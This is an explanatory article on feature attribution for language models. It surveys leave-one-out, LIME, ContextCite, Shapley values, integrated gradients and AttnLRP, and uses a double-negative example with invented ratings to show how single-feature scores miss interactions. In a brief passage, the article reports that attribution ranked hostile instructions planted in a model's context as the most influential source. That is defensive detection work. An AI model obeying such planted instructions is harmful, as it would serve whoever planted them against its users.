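# Feature attribution for language models, and why single-feature scores miss interactions

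## Measuring what each part of a prompt contributes

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by splitting the input into parts and giving each part a score for its effect on that output. Several early methods came from computer vision, where they highlighted the regions of a picture that a classifier relied on. Researchers now apply the same idea to large language models, where the input is a prompt, such as a film review, a question with documents attached, or a patient's list of symptoms.

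Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as a running example. A model that rates sentiment reads it and returns a positive rating, and nothing else. Anyone who wants to know which of the six words mattered has to find out by experiment: alter the sentence, run the model again, see how far the rating moves. (Gradient methods avoid the reruns by calculating how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, but they need access to the model's internals, and the seller of a commercial model often provides only text.)

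### Features and masking

A feature is any unit of the input we choose to score. For the acting sentence, the obvious unit is the word, which gives six features. Language models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider tokens too fine to be useful in many cases and prefer paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a model's answer back to the material in its prompt, and mostly uses sentences as the unit.

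The choice of features determines how precisely the scores can locate an influence. With words as features, one might learn that "dull" lowered a film review's rating. With sentences as features, one learns which remark lowered it, but not which word. If the prompt contains ten encyclopedia articles and each article is a feature, the scores show which article the answer depended on, but not which part of it. Coarse features can also hide interactions. If "never fails" is a single feature, the scores can't show how the two negatives combine.

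Scoring the sentences of a long document takes less computation than scoring its words, because there are far fewer of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore score sentences first and break only a few of them into phrases or words. This works if the scores of larger units are a good guide to the scores of the smaller units within them. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. That is reassuring for this kind of question, but the match would fail for a paragraph whose sentences matter only in combination.

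Measuring a feature's effect requires masking it, which means removing the feature or replacing it with a neutral filler, then running the model on the result. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes replacement with a special blank token as standard practice for text. Masking "never" in this way gives "Her acting ____ fails to impress". ContextCite deletes the text instead. Researchers disagree about whether a model's behaviour on masked sentences reliably indicates its behaviour on ordinary ones.

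Some notation makes the rest easier. Let $N$ be the set of all the features in a prompt, and let $S$ be any selection from them. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output, as one number, when the features in $S$ stay in place and all the others are masked. So $v(N)$ is the output on the intact sentence and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output when every word is blank. (Some papers let $S$ stand for the masked features. Here it always means the ones that stay.)

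The values of $v$ contain everything that masking can reveal about a prompt, but there can be too many to compute. Six words allow $2^6 = 64$ selections, and one could run the model on all of them. One of the ContextCite examples has 98 sentences, which allow about $3 \times 10^{29}$ selections. Every practical method therefore runs the model on a small share of the selections and summarises the results.

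Defining $v$ also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in attribution based on Shapley values (averages of a feature's effect over many selections). Two analysts who represent absent features differently can get different scores from the same model and sentence without either making a mistake.

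### Turning the output into one number

A classifier makes this easy, because it already computes a probability $p$ for each class. Many methods convert that probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, about 2.2 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99. The conversion matters near the ends of the scale. Suppose one word moves a model from 0.5 to 0.6 and another moves it from 0.90 to 0.99. The two shifts are nearly equal in probability, but the second is about six times as large in log-odds, which reflects that it cut the combined probability of the other classes by nine tenths, from 0.10 to 0.01. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes them an awkward target for the regressions that many attribution methods use.

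Generated text has no single class to look up. The usual solution is to hold the original answer fixed. One runs the model on the full prompt and saves its response. Then, for each masked version of the prompt, one computes how probable it is that the model would produce that same response, word for word. A language model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average that sum over the $\ell$ tokens of the response:

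$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(r_t \mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}, x_S)$$

Here $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original response and $x_S$ is the prompt with only the features in $S$ kept. Kang and colleagues use the same quantity and call it negative log-perplexity. ContextCite uses the log-odds of the whole response, and it can also trace just one sentence of the response.

All of these methods need the model's token probabilities. When an interface returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new response to each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original response. They found that some similarity measures produced explanations close to those based on probabilities.

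For generated text, $v$ measures how likely the model is to repeat its answer, not whether the answer is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a sentence in its context and makes a false claim as a result. The misread sentence rightly gets a high score because it caused the claim, but it doesn't support the claim, so attribution scores will mislead a reader who treats them as citations.

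### Leave-one-out scores and additive models

The simplest score for a feature $i$ is the drop in output when that feature alone goes missing:

$$\text{leave-one-out}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The score for "never" is the rating of the full sentence minus the rating of "Her acting ____ fails to impress". Kang and colleagues report that this mask turns the rating from positive to negative, so "never" gets a large positive score. The method needs one run of the model for the intact prompt and one more for each feature. Liu and colleagues point out that with a long context, this can take orders of magnitude more compute than writing the answer did. Much of their paper is about reducing that compute, for instance by using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one.

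Leave-one-out only ever looks at the full prompt with one hole in it. Whether that is enough depends on how the features combine, and the easiest case is an additive model. This is a model whose output is a constant plus one fixed contribution from each feature present:

$$\hat v(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i$$

If each feature of a prompt added the same amount to $v$ whatever else was in the prompt, single-feature scores would completely describe $v$. Leave-one-out would recover every $b_i$ exactly, and removing any group of features would lower $v$ by the sum of their scores.

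Sometimes a model's behaviour is close to additive. In a ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using a context of 98 sentences, two of which account for most of the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked sentences at random, the results fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing those two sentences. The effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

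An interaction is whatever an additive model leaves over. For two features $i$ and $j$, with everything else masked, it is

$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is zero if the pair's effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects. It is positive if the pair raises the output by more than that sum, and negative if by less, as happens when both members carry the same information. Kang and colleagues found both positive and negative interactions when they asked a model about a photograph and it replied that a dog was playing with a basketball. The image patches with the dog and those with the ball contributed more together than the sum of their separate effects, whereas patches showing different parts of the dog were partly redundant. In the acting sentence, "never" and "fails" interact because one reverses the other. The order of an interaction is the number of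 features in it, so a pair has order two.

### Faithfulness

Nobody should expect real prompts to be exactly additive, so the useful thing to know is how far off an additive description is. To find out, researchers fit a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the language model's output on masked versions of one prompt. They then compare its predictions with the model's real outputs on masks that played no part in the fitting. The usual measure is faithfulness, or $R^2$:

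$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat v(S) - v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(v(S) - \bar v\big)^2}$$

The numerator adds up the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator adds up the squared errors from guessing the average output $\bar v$ every time. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. At 0.8, the surrogate's squared error is a fifth of what the constant guess would give. The sums in principle run over every possible selection, but Kang and colleagues use 10,000 random masks for each prompt.

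Negative values mean that the predictions are worse than the constant guess. A surrogate fitted well to this kind of mask should rarely produce them, but scores computed by another rule easily can when someone adds them up and treats the total as a prediction. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a faster successor to SPEX, cite negative values for SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

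A random mask typically blanks about half of the features, so $R^2$ mostly measures a surrogate's accuracy on badly damaged prompts. A surrogate could be accurate on those and still be poor near the intact prompt, or the other way round. To stay close to the original text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues limited one of their methods to masking a few units at a time.

### What the scores are for

The scores explain one output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls this local explanation and gives a single patient's diagnosis as an example. Global explanation instead describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A high score for "never" in the acting sentence is no evidence that the model treats "never" as a positive word in general.

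Feature attribution is closely related to data attribution, which traces an output to examples in the training set, and to component attribution, which traces it to parts of the network such as individual neurons. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish the three in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The techniques overlap heavily but differ in practice in what they remove. Removing a training example properly requires retraining the model, whereas masking a word only requires running it again.

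One reason to compute these scores is to find out what went wrong. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in a model's context, their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Another reason is to catch a model that relies on an irrelevant cue, like the image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. The scores may also help someone justify a decision. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physician who uses a language model to help with a diagnosis and then has to explain the decision to the patient. They suggest that attribution could identify which symptoms led the model to its conclusion.

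Researchers disagree about how to handle interactions. Some keep one score per feature as a summary because additive surrogates are often quite faithful, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. Others, including Kang and Butler, also want to score combinations of features, because single scores miss effects like that of "never fails". Still others would skip the scores, change the input in the one way they care about, and see whether the output changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) supports this last position. Its main theorem shows that, without strong extra assumptions, common attribution methods cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how a model would respond to such a change.

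## The case for one score per feature

The context in the Antarctica example has 98 sentences. Scoring each sentence gives 98 numbers, which a reader can sort from highest to lowest and read until they get small. The same context contains 4,753 pairs of sentences and 152,096 groups of three. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) propose a way of scoring pairs in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, but acknowledge that interaction scores become hard to interpret as the number of features or the size of the groups grows.

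Single scores have two other advantages. Some methods need little compute to produce them, even for long prompts, and some derive them from stated axioms, which gives anyone who accepts the axioms a reason to accept the scores. No method is best in both respects.

### Fitting an additive model

LIME explains one prediction of a classifier by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around it. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, so it uses only inputs and outputs. For a text, the steps are these:

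1. Make many variants of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the classifier on every variant and record the output.
3. Fit an additive model to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original and letting only a few words have non-zero coefficients.
4. Report the coefficients as scores.

A word's score is roughly how much its presence raises the output, averaged over the variants. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for code to sort a list. If the model writes something completely different whenever "sort" is missing, "sort" gets a high score.

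The user chooses how many variants to run. The variants are a random sample, so the scores are estimates, and a second sample will give slightly different ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME's scores. Running more variants makes the scores steadier but takes more computation.

ContextCite applies the same idea to generated answers, with log-odds as $v$. It gives every possible selection of sentences the same chance of being drawn. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then look for the coefficients that minimise

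$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(v(S_k)-b_0-\sum_{i\in S_k} b_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i} |b_i|$$

where $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the selections they ran. The first part is the ordinary squared error of the surrogate. The second is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, known as LASSO, which pushes the small ones to exactly zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes.

The penalty lets ContextCite work with fewer runs of the model. An ordinary fit with 98 coefficients and a constant needs at least 99 runs, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the Antarctica surrogate with 32. This only works if few of the sentences matter. To check that, they counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two. When Llama-3-8B summarised a set of news articles and answered a set of questions, its statements usually depended on a small number of sentences,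 even when the context had many.

The ContextCite paper tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the one, three or five sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the model's statement fell. The other drew random selections of sentences, added up the scores in each, and checked whether the totals ranked the selections in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives: leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning between sentence and answer, and attention weights (the numbers inside the model that set how much one token draws on another). Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

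The test on random selections measures only order, so it would not detect a surrogate that ranks the selections correctly but gets the size of the effects wrong. This error hardly matters to someone who only wants to know which sentences to read first.

### Shapley values and their axioms

A least-squares fit predicts the model's output, but its coefficients need not divide credit fairly. Shapley values come with an argument that they do. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In feature attribution, the features are the members, and $v(S)$ is what the team $S$ can win without the other features.

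Start with a fully masked prompt and restore the features one at a time, in random order. When feature $i$ comes back, the output changes by some amount. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

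Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They used BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, to classify companies by industry, and varied two words in a company's description. The model returned these probabilities:

| Description of the company | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| a leading marketplace | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| a leading AI marketplace | 0.82 | 0.03 |
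| a leading lending marketplace | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| a leading AI lending marketplace | 0.56 | 0.33 |

In the finance column, restoring "AI" first lowers the probability by 0.13, from 0.16 to 0.03. Restoring it after "lending" lowers the probability by 0.49, from 0.82 to 0.33. The Shapley value of "AI" is the average of these two changes, −0.31. The same calculation gives 0.48 for "lending". The two scores add up to 0.17, which is the difference in probability between the full description and the one with neither word.

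That sum is no accident. Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every selection get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if $v$ is the sum of two other value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

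The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The proof is short, and it also shows what happens to interactions. First extend the definition of an interaction from pairs to groups of any size:

$$w(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R)$$

For a single feature, $w(T)$ is the effect of restoring that feature to a fully masked prompt, and for a pair it is the formula in the previous section. The value $v(S)$ equals $v(\varnothing)$ plus the sum of $w(T)$ over every non-empty group $T$ inside $S$. So any value function is a constant plus one term for each non-empty group $T$, which equals $w(T)$ when every feature in $T$ is present and zero otherwise.

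Now divide one such bonus. Features outside $T$ never affect it, so Dummy gives them zero. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so Symmetry gives them equal scores, and Completeness makes those scores add up to $w(T)$. Each member therefore gets $w(T)/|T|$. Linearity lets us add up the bonuses:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{w(T)}{|T|}$$

In the finance column, "AI" alone contributes −0.13 and its interaction with "lending" contributes −0.36. Adding half of the interaction to the contribution of "AI" alone gives −0.13 − 0.18 = −0.31 again.

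The axioms are also useful in practice. Completeness lets an analyst say that one section of a document accounts for 40% of a rating. Linearity helps when a commercial model gives slightly different answers to the same prompt. The scores for the average answer equal the average of the scores, so an analyst can repeat the calculation and take the mean. However, the theorem does not determine which $v$ to use.

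### Computing them for longer prompts

Exact Shapley values take $2^n$ runs of the model for $n$ features, which is infeasible for 98 sentences. They can instead be estimated by sampling random orders. Restoring the features in one such order gives one measurement of each feature's contribution. Averaging over more orders reduces the error in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders. For 98 sentences, 100 orders take about 9,700 runs, while ContextCite takes 32.

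KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017 as part of SHAP, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It fits an additive model to masked prompts, but with a particular weight on each selection:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the intact prompt and for the fully masked one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on those two. If the regression includes every selection, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, users fit the surrogate to a sample of the selections. Like LIME, KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, and the user decides how many times to run the model.

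KernelSHAP's weights are largest for prompts that are almost empty or almost complete. With 98 sentences, the selections that keep just one sentence have about 25 times the total weight of the selections that keep 49. ContextCite draws every selection with equal chance, so nearly all of its selections keep around half of the sentences. As a result, the two methods can divide an interaction differently. If three sentences raise the output only when all three are present, KernelSHAP assigns each a third of the effect. An unweighted fit to uniformly drawn selections assigns each a quarter, so the scores add up to only three quarters of the effect. For pairs, both methods assign each sentence half.

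### Methods that use the model's internals

Anyone with access to the network itself can avoid masking. Integrated gradients work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, and adds up how sensitive the output $f$ is to each number along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

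A token's score is the sum of this quantity over all the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so each one is a share of the difference between the output on the prompt and the output on the baseline. The scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline. An analyst might use embeddings of all zeros, or those of a filler token, and any token that already equals its baseline gets a score of zero. Software approximates the integral by calculating gradients at points on the line, typically tens or hundreds of them. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many tokens there are.

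Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, can be derived from axioms, but the two methods can disagree. Baniecki and colleagues compare them on the function $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, with a baseline of zero. Shapley values divide the interaction $x_1x_2^2$ equally between the two inputs. Integrated gradients give a third of it to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, because the squared input has more effect along the path from the baseline. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the output is 5. The Shapley values are then 3 and 2, and the integrated gradients are about 2.33 and 2.67. Both pairs add up to 5, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders, so even a reader who needs only a ranking has to choose a method.

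Chen and Guo prefer Shapley values for text because integrated gradients require input that can vary smoothly, and words are discrete. One can use embeddings instead, but they argue that converting words to embeddings may not preserve relations between the words, such as "strong" being more positive than "weak".

Relevance propagation takes another route through the network. It starts with the output and works backwards layer by layer, dividing the output among the units that produced it, until it reaches the tokens. In an ordinary layer, unit $j$ adds up the activations $a_i$ of the units before it, each multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$. The rule for passing its relevance $R_j$ back is proportional:

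$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have attention layers. These multiply attention weights by information from the tokens, and both depend on the prompt, so the proportional rule isn't enough. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for such operations. For a product, it gives half of the relevance to each factor, as Shapley values do.

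AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens. It uses the least compute of the methods here but needs the most access to the network, because it uses the weights and all the intermediate results. Baniecki and colleagues describe its faithfulness on language and vision tasks as state of the art.

AttnLRP's scores are harder to explain. They describe how one particular calculation produced the output, not how the output would change if a token were missing. In a small transformer that adds whole numbers, Baniecki and colleagues found that AttnLRP gave a minus sign and the number after it scores of opposite sign. These scores make little sense unless the reader knows that the two tokens belong together.

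### Shapley values for generated text

FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues developed for programming tasks, works even with commercial models that return only text. It splits the prompt into meaningful units. For a written specification, a second language model splits the text, and the software checks that the pieces recombine into exactly the original. For source code, a parser separates the function's declaration and each of its main statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes units in various combinations, has the model answer each shortened prompt, and uses the similarity between the new answer and the original one as $v$. It computes Shapley values from these similarities.

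Splitting the prompt into units reduces the computation most. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, grouping 200 tokens into 8 units reduces the number of possible selections from $2^{200}$, a 61-digit number, to $2^8$, or 256. The result is also easier to read. In one of their code-generation examples, two units account for more than 78% of the total score.

To test the method, they inserted text into prompts, choosing text that could not have influenced the answer, such as a nonsensical sentence about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed the same word for word. Across four models and two tasks (writing code and summarising it), the added sentence had a median score of 0 and a mean score between 0.010 and 0.049. Random scores averaged between 0.161 and 0.194.

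A harder version used text from a different programming task instead of nonsense. Vitale and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini assign scores directly from each prompt and answer. FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant text significantly lower scores than GPT-5-mini did in six of eight comparisons, although the differences were small. On code that GPT-4.1-nano wrote, GPT-5-mini's average was lower (0.014 against 0.025), but not significantly. GPT-5-mini can also detect that a passage looks out of place without any information about how another model used it.

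These results show that FeatureSHAP rarely credits irrelevant text, but not that it ranks the influential parts correctly. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the correct attribution is known only for the irrelevant text.

They also surveyed 37 people, nearly half of them PhD students and about a fifth from industry. Participants looked at six examples with the scores shown as highlighting, and rated how well the highlighting matched the important parts and how useful it was. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both. Since participants couldn't see inside the model either, the first rating measures whether the scores looked plausible. One participant worried about accepting code that did the highlighted things well and ignored the rest, a reasonable concern with any ranking.

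A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so a changed answer does not prove that a changed word mattered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of answers. They replace one token with another that has a similar embedding, collect many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, and test whether the two sets differ by more than answers to the same prompt do. A token's score is the size of that difference. The method requires sampled answers and a way to turn them into embeddings, but no access to the model's internals. With five replacements per token and 20 answers per altered prompt, a 50-token prompt would require 5,000 answers. In one example, they used the scores to find that the answer to a request for legal advice depended on a person's name. They illustrate the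 method and check its settings but do not compare it with rival methods, because they regard the task as new.

### Financial text

To check whether Shapley values agree with what a financial analyst would expect, Chen and Guo turned those expectations into further axioms. For example, a phrase that raises the output in every possible context must not have a negative score, and replacing a word with a more positive one must not lower its score. They proved that Shapley values satisfy these axioms and several others, including rules for comparing two phrases in one model and the same phrase in two models. Shapley values do not satisfy another plausible rule, for comparing a phrase in one model with a different phrase in another.

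The first rule is easy to prove. A Shapley value is an average of differences, so if none of the differences is negative, the average isn't either. Leave-one-out scores also satisfy the rule, since each is one of those differences. Agreement with this kind of intuition is therefore a minimum requirement more than a reason to choose Shapley values over simpler scores.

Chen and Guo's largest test used annual reports, in which companies listed in the United States have to describe the risks they face, usually under about five headings. They had GPT-5.2 rate the overall risk from 0 to 10, treated all the text under each heading as one feature, and used an empty text as the baseline. They repeated the calculation 30 times. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the average rating was 10.0. Credit risks contributed 4.04 of that, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.92 to 4.15, and market and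 liquidity risks contributed 2.75. General risk factors, which would apply to almost any firm, contributed 0.22. Each calculation took about ten seconds on average.

The order was stable where the scores were far apart. The headings on credit risks and on market and liquidity risks kept their places in all 30 runs. Three headings with scores close to 1 kept swapping places. Chen and Guo also found that removing the top-scoring headings changed the rating much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones.

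Those are good signs for the method. The agreement with history is weaker evidence, because the bank collapsed in March 2023, well before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the model's rating of the report may reflect training data about the collapse.

Wells Fargo's 2024 report also got 10.0, the top of the scale. A cap like this makes leave-one-out scores unreliable. If a report has three headings and any one of them is enough for a rating of 10, removing a single heading changes nothing, so all three get a leave-one-out score of 0. Their Shapley values are 3.33 each, because each heading gets credit for the orders in which it comes first.

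The headings also affect the scores. Credit risks contributed 2.16 to Wells Fargo's rating under the company's own headings. When Chen and Guo sorted the text into standard headings, some of the mortgage risks moved into the credit group and its contribution rose to 3.18.

To measure changes over time, they used the previous year's text as the baseline. Comparing the shoe company Crocs in 2021 with 2020, they found the largest increase, 2.80, in financial and accounting risks. The company had taken on debt to buy another brand. The score for economic risks fell by 0.70 as the pandemic eased. These single-feature scores summarize seventeen pages in a form that an analyst can check against the text.

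### What a ranking leaves out

Shapley values include every interaction in the prompt and split each one equally among the features that take part in it. Critics often say that single scores ignore interactions, but this is wrong about Shapley values.

Chen and Guo gave FinBERT, a smaller language model that rates the tone of financial text, a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings. "Strong" scored 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When they changed "strong" to "stable", "stable" scored 0.57 and the score of "earnings" rose to 0.34. Their explanation is that "stable" is vague until one knows what is stable, so the two words work together. The scores reflected this, but someone who saw only the second pair could not tell whether "earnings" was positive by itself or because of "stable".

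Many uses of attribution scores don't require knowing whether a feature matters alone or in combination with others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their ContextCite scores to shorten the context, keeping only the top-scoring sentences, and had Llama-3-8B answer again. Keeping between 2 and 16 sentences made the answers more accurate on HotpotQA, where sentences often matter in combination. If two facts are useful only together, each gets part of the credit, so both are likely to be kept.

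They also gave the model only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether its earlier answer followed from them. This check separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than checking against the whole context. Finding hostile instructions in a prompt is the same kind of task, since a person only has to know where to look.

A reader who wants more detail can also start from the ranking and break down only the top two or three scores. Baniecki and colleagues show how to split any feature's score into the feature's own effect and the influence of every other feature on it, with parts that add up to the original score.

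The defence is weakest for questions about a particular change to the prompt, because an average over many masked versions may not predict the effect of one edit. It is also weak when two features each lower the output alone but raise it together, as "never" and "fails" do.

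## Why single scores fail on a double negative

"Never" and "fails" are each negative on their own, but "Her acting never fails to impress" is praise. Four made-up ratings are enough to show how single-feature scoring works on such a pair.

### A worked example

Keep the rest of the sentence fixed, so that only "never" and "fails" are features. Suppose a sentiment model rates the four possible versions like this, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism:

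| Version | Rating (invented) |
|---|---|
| Her acting ____ ____ to impress | 1 |
| Her acting never ____ to impress | −2 |
| Her acting ____ fails to impress | −3 |
| Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |

Restoring "never" alone takes the rating from 1 to −2, an effect of −3. Restoring "fails" alone takes it from 1 to −3, an effect of −4. If these effects simply added up, the full sentence would get 1 − 3 − 4 = −6. It gets 3, so the interaction is 9:

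$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{never})-v(\text{fails})+v(\text{neither})=3+2+3+1=9$$

The Shapley value of each word is its separate effect plus half of the interaction, which is −3 + 4.5 = 1.5 for "never" and −4 + 4.5 = 0.5 for "fails". This equals the average of the changes from restoring the word first and restoring it second, which are −3 and 6 for "never" and −4 and 5 for "fails".

So both words get positive scores, even though each one alone lowers the rating. Kang and colleagues report that single-score methods give the same signs on this sentence.

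The scores work as a division of credit, since restoring both words raises the rating by 2, and 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2. But they are misleading when read as the effects of individual words. Restoring "fails" lowers this model's rating by 4 when "never" is missing and raises it by 5 when "never" is present. Its score of 0.5 is the midpoint of those two effects.

Leave-one-out gives 6 for "never" and 5 for "fails". Deleting either word from the full sentence does lower the rating by that word's score. But the scores add up to 11, while the two words together raise the rating by only 2. Each score includes the whole interaction (−3 + 9 and −4 + 9), so the sum counts it twice.

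With all six words as features, the Shapley values would also average over versions without "acting" or "impress". The numbers would change, but the Shapley values would still split a pair's interaction in half between its two words.

### How much an additive summary loses

Faithfulness measures the loss. The four ratings have a mean of −0.25, and their squared distances from it add up to 22.75. The table compares the ratings with two additive predictions. One is the least-squares fit. The other adds the Shapley value of each word present to the true rating of the blank version.

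| Words present | Rating | Best additive fit | 1 plus Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | −1.25 | 1 |
| "never" | −2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| "fails" | −3 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| both | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| **R²** | | **0.11** | **−0.78** |

For this sentence, the best fit using one number per word misses every rating by 2.25, a quarter of the interaction. Its squared errors add up to 20.25, so the highest possible R² is 1 − 20.25/22.75, or about 0.11.

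The Shapley prediction is exactly right for the blank version and the full sentence, but it misses the other two versions by 4.5 each. Its squared errors add up to 40.5, so R² is about −0.78, and guessing −0.25 every time would do better. The least-squares fit also uses 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". It differs only in its constant, which it can lower to −1.25 to spread the error across all four versions. This is one way SHAP can have negative faithfulness.

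Leave-one-out scores do even worse by this measure. Subtracting 6 for removing "never" and 5 for removing "fails" from the full sentence's score gives a prediction of −8 for the blank version, whose actual score is 1. That single error brings R² down to −2.56. A low R² means that the scores can't stand in for the model in general, but the other three predictions are exact, so the scores still work for someone who only wants to know what happens when one word is removed.

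### Two models with equal scores

A defender of Shapley values can reasonably say that nobody should use them as a predictor, but then it matters what a reader can infer from them.

In a second invented sentiment model, "never" always adds 1.5 and "fails" always adds 0.5. The model rates the blank version 1, the version with only "never" 2.5, the version with only "fails" 1.5, and the full sentence 3. The two words don't interact in this model, yet it gives the blank version and the full sentence the same ratings as the model in the worked example, and the Shapley values are also the same, 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails".

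Deleting "fails" lowers the rating to −2, which is criticism, in the worked example, but only to 2.5, which is still praise, in the additive model. Deleting "never" instead leaves −3 in the worked example and 1.5 in the additive model. An analyst who had only the scores and the rating of the full sentence could not tell which model's results to expect.

These two models are not a freak coincidence. For two features, the definition of the Shapley value gives

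$$\phi_{\text{never}}-\phi_{\text{fails}}=v(\text{never})-v(\text{fails})$$

The scores therefore determine the difference between the ratings of the two one-word versions (here, one point) but not the ratings themselves. Any model that rates the blank version 1, the full sentence 3, and "never" one point above "fails" has these scores. It could rate "never" and "fails" −2 and −3, 2.5 and 1.5, or 100 and 99, so the rating after "fails" is deleted could be any number.

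The model gives four ratings, but the blank rating and the two scores are only three numbers. The missing number is the interaction, which is 9 here. Reporting it alongside the scores lets a reader work out all four ratings, which is the basic argument for scoring combinations as well as single words.

The Shapley values in this example, 1.5 and 0.5, are the correct averages, computed without sampling or approximation. However, they do not determine what happens when one word is removed, and more computation would not change that.

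### Synergy, redundancy and reversal

Some kinds of interaction distort single scores more than others. We can sort them by comparing a feature's effect when its partner is absent with its effect when its partner is present. The difference between those two effects is the interaction.

- **Synergy:** the feature does more when its partner is present. Ask a model where the director of a certain film was born. One sentence in the prompt names the director, another gives that person's birthplace, and neither is much use without the other.
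- **Redundancy:** the feature does less when its partner is present. In a review that calls a film both "excellent" and "superb", either word alone would have made the point.
- **Reversal:** the feature does the opposite when its partner is present. "Good" raises a rating by itself and lowers it after "not".

Here are invented numbers for the three cases, with the features in the order just given:

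| Kind | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy: director, birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Redundancy: "excellent", "superb" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
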